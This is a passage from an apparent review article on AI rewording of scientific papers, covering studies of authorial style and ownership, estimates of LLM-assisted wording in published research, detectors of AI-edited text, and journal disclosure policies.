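The participants, however, rated the edited drafts as just as representative of their style as their unaided writing, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future when style is important. Part of the mismatch may come from the measurement. The program compared each edited text with a couple of samples from different tasks, and most people write an apology differently from wedding vows. Participants may also have tried less hard than they would in real life, because the details were invented and nobody would receive the letters.

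Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining gap. Participants may have overlooked traces of the model's style, or the program may have measured features that they don't consider part of their style. If the second is right, it is hard to say they lost anything, since people have some authority over what sounds like them. But a scientist's usual wording also helps her readers judge how strong a claim is. They could still lose that clue, and she can't protect it if she doesn't notice the change.

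She does have one advantage over Baumler and colleagues' participants, which is that she can paste her original sentences back in. They had no draft of their own and had to restore their style by editing the model's sentences.

### Feeling like the owner

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is yours, whether or not you legally own it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) found in early experiments with GPT-3 that this feeling doesn't determine whose name people put on a text. Thirty people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI draft for another, chose a third from three AI versions and received the fourth already written.

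Participants tended to say that the three AI postcards should belong to the AI, including the one they had edited. But when they posted the cards on a website with a blank author field, most entered only their own name. For each kind of AI postcard, six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned the AI. Similarly, the academics in the DesignWrite case had signed drafts by a human ghostwriter.

In a second experiment, 96 people picked the author from a list that included the AI, and 71 of them credited it. The list probably explains much of the increase, since some people may not have realized they could name an AI. However, Draxler and colleagues had also changed other details. When participants believed that a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the card, 79 credited Sasha. Several of those who wouldn't credit an AI called it a tool, and one compared it to Word.

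People feel more ownership of a text when they contribute more to it. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024), 31 people created short stories of 150 to 200 words. They wrote one story alone and had GPT-3.5 write the others from prompts of different lengths. They then rated how much each story felt like theirs, from 1 to 7.

| What the participant wrote | Average ownership |
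|---|---|
| A prompt of 3 words | 1.80 |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 |
| The whole story | 6.29 |

Of these conditions, the one with the longest prompt is closest to paraphrasing. That prompt was as long as the story itself, and many of the longer prompts read like partly finished stories, which the model then reworded. Participants wrote almost as much as they did for the unaided story but felt clearly less ownership of the result. In a further experiment, even longer prompts brought no additional benefit.

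If papers work the same way, the nurse researcher will probably feel less attached to a paraphrase than to her draft, even though she wrote every sentence being paraphrased. The loss may be smaller than it was for the stories, because her paper also reports a study she designed and ran, whereas a story about three computer-supplied nouns consists of little besides its telling.

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are old models, but later results point in the same direction. Joshi and Vogel (2025) used GPT-4.5 in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*. To submit a short prompt, people had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Among 29 participants, both methods produced longer prompts and stronger feelings of ownership. Participants always used the ordinary version first, so practice may explain part of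 the gain. In a follow-up with 30 people, AI suggestions about what to add made the prompts longer still without increasing ownership. Perhaps people don't feel that what they add is their own contribution when an AI suggests it.

Joshi and Vogel also describe an experiment by Li and colleagues that is closer to the nurse researcher's situation. People felt more ownership when AI edited their writing than when it did the writing, and they would accept lower pay in return for its help. Abdulhai and colleagues' heavy users, who found their essays less in their own voice, also fit this pattern. The claim that people sign AI text they don't feel they own rests on narrower evidence. Draxler and colleagues ran both experiments behind it, in which people posted imaginary postcards, and the team warns that academic writing has its own rules and practices. Since a chatbot can't go on the byline, a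 scientist has to decide whether to mention it elsewhere.

*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) cites evidence that people assign credit based on the type and amount of an AI's contribution and how much initiative the AI took. In a full paraphrase, the AI contributes a lot, because it replaces almost every sentence, but takes little initiative, because the author requested the paraphrase and supplied the content. How much credit the author loses may therefore depend on whether a reader is thinking of amount or initiative. The paper adds that even a complete record of who contributed what cannot establish who is responsible when a judgment shaped by AI causes harm.

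### Catching a change before approving it

None of these experiments had scientists check a model's edits to their own papers. Participants worked on strangers' abstracts or on text a model had drafted for them, and nobody counted the changes of meaning they failed to reverse. We can only infer from these somewhat different tasks whether a scientist's approval works as a safeguard for a paraphrased paper.

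The most encouraging evidence comes from the wedding vows and apology letters, where Baumler and colleagues' participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts. One changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". People do notice when a draft gets the details of their own story wrong, so the nurse researcher would probably notice if the paraphrase changed her 24 nurses to 42. But nobody knows how many errors the participants left in, and a missing hedge such as "somewhat" is much harder to spot than the wrong video service.

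Other findings suggest that people miss small changes of this kind. The editors in Hazra and colleagues' study were more confident when an abstract read smoothly, and a sentence usually reads more smoothly after a model drops a hedge. *When No One Owns the Judgment* also describes a study by Kim and colleagues, who traced an AI's influence through its conversations with users. The AI may have had little effect on the overall direction of the work, but it had more effect on small decisions that users didn't always recognise. Choosing whether to write that short sleep "affects" or "impairs" recall is a similarly small decision.

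Because the paper is her own, the nurse researcher knows what she did and didn't measure, which should help her catch errors like the one about caffeine. But she also knows what she meant, so she may read that meaning into a sentence that no longer expresses it, much as people overlook typing errors in their own prose.

She can't count on catching the change later either, because people's memory for who wrote what is poor. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write one sentence about each. Participants used a chatbot for the ideas, the sentences, both or neither. About a week later they saw the sentences again, mixed with new ones, and had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

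Any use of the chatbot made participants' answers less accurate, and mixed work was the hardest to remember. When participants had their own idea but the chatbot helped word it, their odds of correctly identifying the source of the wording were 63% lower than when they had done everything themselves. If people were right about nine out of ten of their unaided sentences (odds of 9 to 1), a 63% reduction would leave odds of about 3.3 to 1, or roughly 77% correct. The odds of correctly identifying the source of the idea fell even more, by 86%, although the idea had been their own. Participants also overestimated how well they had done.

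The result about ideas probably doesn't apply to a paper's main finding, because a researcher who ran a study of 24 nurses won't forget within a week that she ran it. The result about wording could well apply to papers. If a referee asks three months later why the paper says that short sleep "impairs" recall, she may sincerely defend the word as her own when a model chose it. Keeping her original draft would let her check.

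A simple experiment could test approval directly. Researchers could have a model paraphrase scientists' unpublished drafts and ask each scientist to approve the result, showing some a clean page and others tracked changes. Comparing the approved versions with the drafts would show how many altered claims remained. The researchers would then need to ask the scientists about each one, because an author who sees that "may suggest" has become "suggests" might decide she had been too cautious and deliberately keep the change.

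## What published papers show, and whether editing can be told from generation

Scientists have been trying out AI rewriting on their own papers since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but nobody assigned them to comparison groups or kept their first drafts. Researchers have to estimate from the published text how many papers a chatbot reworded, because nobody labelled them.

### Counting the words that chatbots overuse

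"Delve" is the best-known word that chatbots overuse, but they also favour plainer ones such as "potential" and "these". *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) used such words to estimate how many biomedical abstracts a language model had helped to write. The method compares the share of abstracts containing a word with the share predicted from the trend before ChatGPT, and attributes the gap to language models.

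In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) refined this method and applied it to 1.2 million open-access papers. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. The share of abstracts that a model reworded must be higher than this gap of 17 percentage points, because some reworded abstracts don't contain "these" and others would have contained it anyway.

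A little algebra gives a better minimum. Let q be the share of all abstracts that contain the word, p the share expected among abstracts no model has touched, r the share among reworded abstracts, and β the share of abstracts that a model reworded. Then

q = (1 − β)p + βr, so β = (q − p) / (r − p)

Nobody knows r, but it can't be more than 1, so β is at least (q − p) / (1 − p). For "these", that is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%.

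Holzwarth and colleagues then counted papers that contained at least one word from a set of markers. If the set is large enough, almost every reworded paper contains one, so r is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. But if the set is too large, almost all papers that weren't reworded contain one too, and the estimate becomes unstable. They chose the set that gave the highest estimate with an acceptable statistical error.

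By this method, 89% of the biomedical papers published in December 2025 showed traces of a model, as did 68% of the abstracts. Earlier figures were much lower, partly because fewer people used chatbots and partly because the older method gave lower estimates. For abstracts in 2024, the older method gave about 14% and the new one gives 31%.

A paper counts towards the 89% even if a model reworded only one paragraph. To compare sections fairly, Holzwarth and colleagues took a random 255-word passage from each. They found traces of model use in 68% of passages from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. The methods figure may be a slight underestimate, since formulaic descriptions of procedures leave less room for words typical of models. Still, scientists seem to use models most in the discussion, where they decide how strongly to state a finding.

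The estimates also vary widely by country. For full papers in 2025, they range from 28% for first authors based in the UK to 85% for those in South Korea. The estimate is 37% for mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest. Before ChatGPT, papers from the rest used the marker words less often, but by 2025 the two groups were almost level. Many marker words are ordinary English words that second-language writers previously used less.

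The weakest part of the method is the projected trend. In the comparison of countries, 95% of all papers from 2025 contained at least one marker word, and the reported estimate of 68% implies that about 84% would have contained one without AI. If scientists had picked up some of these words from reading chatbot prose, so that the correct projection was 88%, the estimate would fall to about 58%. Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated papers and came within two percentage points of the right answer, but they gave the simulation the correct baseline, so it didn't test the projection. Some writers now avoid words like "delve", which would make the estimate too low. Holzwarth and colleagues expect both habits to matter less than direct editing, and point out that over 70% of respondents in a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley said they used AI for help with writing.

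The method provides almost no information about any single paper, because in 2022, 83% of papers already contained at least one of the words used in the country comparison.

### Estimates for other fields

Another approach is to train a classifier on examples. Cong and Zhu (2024), in *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, had GPT-3.5 revise abstracts from before ChatGPT and trained classifiers to tell the revisions from the originals. They took the share of newer abstracts that the classifiers flagged and subtracted the share wrongly flagged among pre-ChatGPT abstracts. For the end of 2023, this gave an estimate of 22% of abstracts in computer science and 3.5% in mathematics.

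Estimates of AI use depend on whether authors use models the way the researchers did to make their examples. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies that estimated AI use in computer science abstracts from early 2024 by comparing them with model-generated text. One estimated 35% and the other 18%, largely because they used different prompts and models.

The table gives recent estimates by field. The engineering figure comes from *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026). The figures for computer science, mathematics and the Nature journals come from a study by Liang and colleagues, which *SciZoom* cites. The figure for four publishers comes from a study by Siler, which Holzwarth and colleagues cite.

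| Papers | Part examined | Period | Estimated share with AI wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine, open access | Full paper | December 2025 | 89% |
| Biomedicine, open access | Abstract | December 2025 | 68% |
| Elsevier, MDPI, Frontiers and PLoS journals | Full paper | 2025 | 57% |
| Civil and environmental engineering | Abstract | 2025 | 26.9% |
| Computer science | Abstract | September 2024 | 22.5% |
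| Nature journals | Abstract | September 2024 | 8.9% |
| Mathematics | Abstract | September 2024 | 7.7% |

The table is not good evidence that medical researchers use AI more than computer scientists do, because the computer science figure is more than a year older and the two teams used different methods. The civil engineering figure comes from the older kind of gap calculation, which for biomedical abstracts gave less than half the newer estimate. Mathematicians seem to use models less for writing than computer scientists do, because Cong and Zhu found a large difference using one method for both fields, and so did Liang's team.

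The measured increase also depends on the choice of marker words. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) covers 1.8 million articles and reports that 31 marker words appeared 81.8% more often than earlier trends predicted. The excess was 130.1% for the 24 words taken from other studies, but 47.3% for the seven the researcher added, including "significant" and "robust", because engineers already used those words a lot. These percentages measure excess word use, not the share of papers affected.

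Marker words such as "delve" can also become more common because more papers are about chatbots and quote their output. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* therefore counts these words separately in papers that mention language models and papers that don't.

### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

Marker words, such as "utilize" in place of "use", are mostly harmless, but hedges matter more. *SciZoom* compares abstracts from four leading machine-learning conferences, using 16,754 papers submitted before ChatGPT's release and 28,192 submitted afterwards. Ten hedges, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8%. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25.

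The average abstract had 177 words in both periods, so the rate fell from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. Most machine-learning abstracts in the earlier period contained none of these hedges.

*SciZoom* argues that if the field had become bolder, assertive words should have increased as hedges declined. It found no such increase, which is the pattern a model would produce by deleting "may" and leaving the rest alone. In the experiments on certainty described earlier, models also strengthened tentative claims more often than they weakened them. Hedging also declined within individual conferences, by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR, so the overall decline isn't just a result of adding new conferences to the later period.

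In Cong and Zhu's experiment, GPT-3.5's revisions contained about a third fewer hedges per abstract than the originals, partly because the revisions were shorter. Five of the six prompts shortened the abstracts by more than a quarter, and an abstract that loses a third of its hedges and a quarter of its words has only about 11% fewer hedges per 1,000 words. The sixth prompt, which asked for a comprehensive revision, cut the length by just over 10%, so the fall in hedges per 1,000 words works out at about 26%.

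Even if GPT-3.5 had revised every abstract in the later period, hedges per 1,000 words would have fallen by between 11% and 26%. The real share of revised abstracts was almost certainly well below 100%, at least in 2023 and 2024. AI editing of this kind fits the direction of the change in *SciZoom*, but it probably can't account for all of it. Newer models may delete more hedges, or authors may have asked for more compelling prose. The field also changed in these years, and an abstract that reports benchmark scores has less to hedge than one that proposes an explanation.

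*SciZoom* also compares two blocks of years without projecting the earlier trend forward, so if hedges were already declining in 2021, part of the fall was not caused by ChatGPT. A better test would check whether hedges declined mainly in abstracts that also contain many marker words. The decline may not continue. Hedges became slightly more common when Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite papers in native-sounding English.

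### Published papers compared with controlled rewrites

Miletić and Falk found a way to separate changes in style from changes in subject. They collected 37,760 computational linguistics papers, some from 2020 to 2022 and the rest from mid-2023 to the end of 2024, and looked for the words whose use had changed most between the two periods. They then checked whether GPT-3.5 had made the same changes in the 3,000 older passages they had it improve.

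The words that shifted both in published papers and in GPT-3.5's edits were almost all general vocabulary. In the papers, "utilize" became more common relative to "use", "comprehensive" relative to "good", and "subsequently" relative to "then". Technical terms changed as well (people wrote more about prompts and less about embeddings), but GPT-3.5 had not made those changes, so they reflect what researchers were working on. The overlap is stronger evidence of AI editing than a before-and-after count of words in the papers, because the same words shifted in the same direction in GPT-3.5's edits, where the model was the only possible cause.

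Miletić and Falk also tried to use 24 features of grammar and vocabulary to predict which period a passage came from. Given one passage from each period, their statistical model would pick the later one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Many later passages were probably written without AI, and others had only been lightly edited, so a clear change across thousands of papers can be very hard to see in one paragraph.

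Connecting words have changed too. According to *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026), "thus" and "hence" have become rarer in AI papers than earlier trends predicted, while "thereby" and "consequently" have become more common. Some connecting words seem to have replaced others, so the loss that van Nuenen found in personal stories may be smaller in science.

Miletić and Falk note that GPT-3.5 also often removed references from the passages it improved. This fault matters more to an author who must answer for her text. Readers can no longer check where a claim came from once its citation is gone, though the sentence may read more smoothly.

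The 20 experts described earlier only modestly preferred the improved passages. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 means no preference, their average preference for the improved versions was 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for excitement and 0.12 for authenticity. The average for trustworthiness doesn't show that some experts clearly trusted the human versions more, while others clearly trusted the improved ones more.

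The choice of passages may have helped the model. Miletić and Falk picked 200 pairs from the 300 in which the two versions differed most, and left out those with obvious flaws in the model's output. They did not ask readers whether the two versions made the same claim, so a rewrite could have scored well for clarity after losing a qualification.

### When light polishing triggers a detector

An editor with a single manuscript needs a different tool from someone counting words in a million papers. Detectors estimate from the text alone whether a model wrote or edited it, and most early ones classified text only as human or AI.

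Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested how AI-text detectors respond to human writing that AI has polished. They had five models polish 300 human-written texts, including abstracts, emails and speeches, to different degrees. They discarded versions that had moved too far from the original, then ran the remaining 14,700 or so and the originals through twelve detectors.

In one example of "extremely minor" polishing, GPT-4o capitalised "i" and "wednesday", added some commas, put film titles in italics and inserted the word "and", which most people would call proofreading. Yet detectors flagged between 10% and 75% of texts minimally polished by GPT-4o as AI-written, depending on the detector. GLTR, an older tool, flagged about 7% of the untouched texts and 41% of those with extremely minor changes.

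Commercial detectors had the same problem. When Llama 2, a small and old model, made extremely minor edits, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. Some detectors hardly distinguished light from heavy polishing, and one flagged 48% of texts with minor changes and 52% of those with major ones. Detectors flagged scientific abstracts least often, but they still flagged an average of 14% of those that GPT-4o had polished, compared with 38% of speeches.

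Saha and Feizi call these results false positives, but whether they are depends on the rule the detector is supposed to enforce. If a journal bans all AI editing, flagging a proofread abstract is correct. If it allows proofreading and bans generated papers, the same result could lead to a false accusation. A detector with only two possible outputs can't serve both journals unless someone resets its threshold.

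Newer detectors add a third category for edited text, which helps but doesn't solve the problem. GPTZero says its updated product labels only 65% of polished documents as "AI Polished". *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, tested five leading detectors, two of them commercial, on peer reviews. All five misclassified some human-written, AI-polished reviews as AI-generated.

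### Scoring the amount of editing

In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) scored how much a model had changed a text instead of giving the text a label. They had models edit human texts using 303 different instructions, from correcting mistakes to adding description, and measured how far each edited version was from its source. Then they trained a language model to predict that distance from the edited version alone. Because the model doesn't have the original when in use, its score is an estimate based on style.

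With suitable thresholds, EditLens was 94.0% accurate at separating human text from text with any AI involvement, and 90.2% accurate at sorting text into human, edited and generated. On Saha and Feizi's texts, EditLens's scores rose with the amount of polishing, while Pangram's mostly stayed near 0 or 1. Three of the four researchers work for Pangram's maker, so they were improving on their own company's product but also had a commercial interest in the result.

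An independent test by Shan and colleagues largely supports them. Given a random human text and a random AI-edited one, the better version of EditLens scored the edited text higher 97% of the time. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, it caught 91% of the edited ones. It was worse at telling edited text from generated text, ranking such pairs correctly 85% of the time.

Shan and colleagues' own classifier had the opposite strengths. It used 14 simple features, such as sentence length and vocabulary variety, and ranked 98% of edited and generated pairs correctly but only 80% of human and edited pairs. Averaging its scores with EditLens's gave 99% and 94%. On this evidence, software can often tell a reworded human text from one that a model wrote from scratch, at least when it has been trained on the kinds of text and models involved. But the prompts asked for fairly heavy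 editing, with changes to 30%, 50% or 70% of the text, so the results may not hold for a grammar check.

An accurate detector can still lead to many false accusations. Suppose a journal allows AI editing but bans AI-generated papers, and 50 of its 1,000 submissions are generated. If a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag 45 generated papers and about 48 permitted ones. When most authors follow the rules, even a small error rate can affect many of them.

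### Marking the edited words

Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, estimated which words a model had changed. To train their detector, they lined up each edited text with its source and labelled every word in the new version as kept, substituted or inserted. They also scored each substituted word by how much its meaning in context differed from that of the word it replaced. The trained detector needs only the finished text.

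It reports the share of words affected (Q) and the average size of the changes to those words (M). Multiplying them gives the overall amount of editing:

S = Q × M

S is 0.2 both when a model lightly rewords 80% of a text, with an average change of 0.25, and when it thoroughly rewrites a quarter of the text, with an average change of 0.8. An editor may care which happened, because light changes across most of the text could be language polishing, while the rewritten quarter could be the whole discussion section.

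MixDetect ranked an edited word from the test texts above an unedited one 88.5% of the time. Finding the changed words within a single text was harder. When Bao and colleagues ranked each text's words by score, the average precision was 0.68, which means that roughly a third of the words near the top were words the model hadn't changed. The scores can suggest which words a model chose, but they can't prove that it chose a particular word.

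The version of MixDetect trained to sort whole texts into three groups had an average F1 of 0.916, compared with 0.881 for a smaller version of EditLens. On emails, which were not in either model's training data, the F1 scores were 0.865 and 0.674. The average score MixDetect gave 86 student essays stayed at 0.011 after the students revised them, but rose to 0.594 when a model edited them. On Saha and Feizi's texts, the score increased from 0.085 for the lightest polishing to 0.317 for the heaviest. This is a clear improvement on detectors that barely distinguished the two, although someone still has to decide what score should count as a problem.

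Both tools can miss deletions, which matter for scientific claims. One of the two measures that Thai and colleagues used to train EditLens does not change when an editor only deletes text. In MixDetect's training data, a deleted word gets no label because it is not in the finished version. If a model only deletes "may" from the nurse researcher's key sentence, there is no edited word to mark.

### Ideas, approval and meaning

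More accurate detectors would still not settle who is responsible for a paper's claims. In the nurse researcher's draft, those who slept less than six hours "made somewhat more errors on a memory test". If a model changes "more" to "fewer", it reverses the finding. The sentence has 21 words, so by Bao and colleagues' formula this change would give it an editing score of at most 0.05, and would add at most 0.0002 to the score of a 5,000-word paper.

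Suppose she had written another sentence in Spanish, "Dormir poco podría afectar la memoria", and a model translated it as "Short sleep might affect memory". The model chose every English word, so a high score from a detector would be justified. But the claim is the same, and "might" preserves the doubt in "podría". Ranking texts by the amount of AI wording would make this harmless translation look far worse than the edit that reversed her result.

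Wording doesn't show who had the ideas. Thai and colleagues point out that if a person writes a paragraph and a model replaces every word with a synonym, the authorship is still mixed, because the person's ideas remain in every sentence. They say they aim to measure change, not to attribute authorship. Conversely, a researcher can take an interpretation from a chatbot and write it up in her own words, leaving no AI-generated text for a detector to find.

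A writer can also start with generated text and reword it. When professional writers edited AI-generated passages, MixDetect's scores fell in 97% of cases. In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues try to separate who created a text from who edited it. Their four categories distinguish human text polished by a model from model text made to look human. This is closer to what a journal wants to know, but whoever wrote the first draft isn't always the source of its ideas. A researcher can write a discussion section from a chatbot's suggestions, or give a model detailed notes and have it write the draft.

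A paper's text doesn't show whether its author checked the AI's edits before approving them. One author might check 300 tracked changes against her data and accept them all, while another accepts the same 300 without reading them. Their files would be identical, so any detector would give both the same score. Bao and colleagues warn that their tool doesn't establish authorship with certainty and shouldn't be the sole basis for a finding of misconduct.

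*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) argues that treating AI-assisted writing mainly as a detection problem distracts from its effects on clarity, citation and recognition. The paper itself uses a classifier to sort 69,209 health informatics articles. This use is reasonable because a few wrong labels matter much less when comparing thousands of papers than when accusing one person.

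For a single paper, a detector can at most give an editor a reason to ask questions. If the editor wants to know whether the AI rewrite changed the meaning, the most useful evidence is the author's original draft.

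## Where journals and research societies draw the line

Editors rarely see that draft, only the finished manuscript and whatever its author has declared. Journals therefore try to decide in advance which kinds of AI rewriting they accept and which kinds authors must disclose.

In *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal (2026) read the public instructions of 32 orthopaedic and general medical journals in March and April 2026. Twenty-nine had an AI policy for authors, and 28 of those required some form of disclosure. They classed one policy as strict and the other 28 as moderate, meaning that authors may use AI if they disclose it.

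The rules are nearly uniform on that scale, but they vary much more when a model has reworded a whole paper. Journals that ask for disclosure disagree about whether it should cover rewording, and some publishers outside medicine don't want a reworded paper at all.

### No AI on the byline

Editors agree most about authorship. In 2023 ICMJE, the World Association of Medical Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, all said that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot be accountable for a paper. Kelly and colleagues call this rule "largely symbolic". That description seems right for paraphrasing, because the nurse researcher never wanted to list a chatbot as an author, and the rule doesn't cover how much of her paper's wording may come from one.

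A formal mathematical proof probably needs a human author less than any other kind of paper does. Even if an AI company posted one that named its model as the author, and proof-checking software confirmed every step, a journal that follows the ICMJE recommendations could not publish it under that byline.

Anyone with the right software could check such a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, but software can't confirm that 24 nurses slept as little as a paper reports, or that nobody measured their caffeine. A reader who doubted that the formal version of the theorem matched the one in the paper would still need somebody to ask.

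### Which rewording an author must declare

Many journals ask authors to disclose AI that helped to "create, review, revise, or edit" a manuscript, but not AI that checked its grammar and spelling. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, criticizes these criteria as unclear. A chatbot that corrects grammar by regenerating the page fits both categories.

Cambridge University Press, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools*, tries to set the boundary by the size of the change. Authors need not declare basic spelling or language checks, minor formatting, or the "incorporation of single words or brief phrases". They must declare text that an AI tool generated, including a translation of their own work, and this clearly covers a paper in which a model has replaced every sentence. The declaration must give the tool's name and version, the dates of use as far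 as possible, and a full description of how they used it.

Size is a poor guide to importance, though. Turning "may suggest" into "suggests" takes out one short word, and single words are exempt. Cambridge partly covers this by holding authors accountable for minimal uses as well and telling them to check the article for unintended consequences. The exemption also has no running total. An author who asks a chatbot about one awkward phrase at a time, two hundred times over, could argue that every answer was a brief phrase. Her paper might end up with as much AI wording as a colleague's full paraphrase, which the colleague has to declare. (She would at least have made two hundred decisions along the way.)

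PLOS, a nonprofit publisher of open-access journals, instead bases its disclosure rule on what the AI is used for. PLOS updated its AI policy in 2026, according to its *Research integrity* page, and Routledge (2026) introduced the changes to *PLOS Medicine* authors in December in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*. According to *PLOS Medicine AI Policy*, a guide from Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks, authors must disclose AI use that generates or revises content, but not AI use that corrects spelling or grammar or rephrases text for clarity. PLOS recommends disclosing the use of AI for translation into English but doesn't require it.

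If the model turned a difference into an effect, it revised the content of the nurse researcher's draft and she has to disclose it, even though she could reasonably say that it only rephrased for clarity. She can't know which happened until she compares the paraphrase with her draft. An author who skips this comparison is the most likely to sincerely believe she has nothing to disclose.

PLOS seems to have relaxed its rule. In April 2026, *PLOS AI Guidelines* (2026), by the manuscript-editing company Enago, quoted a broader version that required authors to report any contribution by AI tools to an article's contents. Enago took this to include language editing. Springer Nature, by contrast, has tightened its rule. Its earlier *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* policy told authors that they did not need to declare "AI assisted copy editing", but its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*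 now says that they should.

Springer Nature's declaration rule is part of a wider framework the publisher announced in September 2026. According to *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance*, editors should consider how an author used AI, its possible effects, how much risk it introduced and whether a person kept appropriate oversight. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), in a version dated August 2026, adds that what matters is the level of risk rather than the type of tool. This avoids the trouble Branas and Levine had with grammar checkers that are also generative models.

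The framework sorts uses of AI into three colours. Green uses, such as having a language model polish the language, support expression or organisation without influencing scholarly judgement. Amber uses "may influence interpretation, framing, emphasis, or evaluative judgement" and need human oversight, verification and disclosure. Red uses, such as generating conclusions and presenting them as a person's own, are forbidden.

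Springer Nature rates "extensive copy editing or writing support" as amber, so a full paraphrase is probably amber too. It doesn't specify how much editing counts as extensive, but its criteria for green uses offer a better test than length. Green uses are likely to be reversible and verifiable, and they introduce no new intellectual content. An author who kept her draft and works through tracked changes can verify and reverse each edit. If she has only the model's clean page, she can't easily do either, even if the model changed just as much.

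Some journals ask for much less disclosure. Planetary Research's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* exempts all AI language improvement from disclosure, including translation and tools that make "significant changes to the tone and form of the original text". Authors remain responsible for every word, and the journal strongly advises against using AI for any other kind of writing. Polar Research's *LLMs (such as ChatGPT) and other artificial intelligence tools* exempts copyediting, including making human-written text more concise. Asking AI to shorten a passage risks removing hedges, because they are often the easiest words to cut.

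ICMJE, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors to disclose any use of AI. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* asks users to name the tool and its purpose, and *Use of AI by Authors* asks for the description in both the cover letter and the paper. ICMJE is less clear about which uses are acceptable. The January 2026 version of *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* describes spelling and grammar correction as generally acceptable, but says editors must consider content generation "in the context of the work". Paraphrasing lies between the two, and ICMJE gives no example of it.

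Medical publishers have started to write more detailed rules themselves. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) reports that the JAMA Network updated its guidance in August 2026, adding a table that shows which AI uses it accepts and giving reasons for the ones it prohibits. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal now require an AI disclosure statement in every published paper. They promise no "penalty" for using AI. Such a rule can cover even minor uses, and their own statement discloses that one of them ran Google searches, which come with AI overviews.

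Finding the applicable rule can take some work. Kelly and colleagues found a journal that still displayed its former publisher's AI policy after changing publishers. Eleven journals called for disclosure in the Methods section and four in a separate section, while others called for it in the cover letter or in several places, or did not specify a location. Oxford University Press revised its guidelines in September 2026 after research found widespread uncertainty among authors about when to disclose AI use, according to Research Information's *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors* (2026).

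### Publishers that want the author's own phrasing

A few publishers prohibit some uses of AI even when authors disclose them. APS Press, the publishing arm of the American Philosophical Society, refuses work if a language model has affected its arguments or style. Authors may use AI for "checking grammar (not adjusting style)", but they must tell their editor about even this use, and the staff then decide whether it was acceptable. The press also prohibits using AI for extended translations.

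This rule protects an author's voice more firmly than any of the rules above, but it is harder to apply than it looks because a chatbot asked only to fix grammar often changes style too. An APS Press author who makes the permitted request may get back text that the press won't publish, and then has to undo the extra changes herself.

The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS 2026) discourages AI help with style but does not ban it. In its October 2026 policy, the journal warns that the more AI has influenced a paper's readability or organisation, the more likely the editors are to reject it without review. Referees and editors "would rather see an author's own phrasing". The journal describes philosophy as an activity by persons, for persons, that aims at understanding as well as truth. It acknowledges that it is erring on the side of restriction while the discipline is undecided.

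The reasoning suits philosophy better than a report on nurses' sleep, because the exact wording of an argument is often a philosophical paper's contribution. Kelly and colleagues found a medical journal that makes a similar distinction, with stricter AI rules for commentaries than for research articles.

BJPS is more lenient about translation, however. Its model disclosure statement is for a paper that ChatGPT translated from German, yet the journal strongly discourages philosophers who write in imperfect English from asking a chatbot for smoother prose. This is odd, because a paper polished this way contains more of its author's own English than a translated one. Perhaps the editors think that someone who writes in her first language has already found her own phrasing, but they don't explain the difference.

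For uses more complex than translation, authors must include the exact wording of their prompts. A draft pasted into a chatbot is part of the prompt, so the rule, read literally, would require authors to include the original text of any paraphrased paper. Readers would need that text to check whether the paraphrase kept the meaning.

Several Chinese journals allow polishing but forbid rewriting led by AI. Yue (2026), in *多家期刊发布AI使用规范* ("Several journals issue rules on AI use"), reports that in August 2026 the journal *Consumer Economics* required authors to produce the core of a paper themselves: its design, theoretical claims, reasoning, data analysis and conclusions. The journal bars AI from taking the lead in generating, rewriting or splicing this material. It also forbids *xigao* ("washing a manuscript"), or rewording a text to disguise its source. AI may help with literature searches,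 proofreading, formatting and language polishing if authors disclose all of it. The *Journal of Guangdong University of Finance & Economics* has a similar ban, and *Vocational and Technical Education* refuses papers that consist mainly of generated content.

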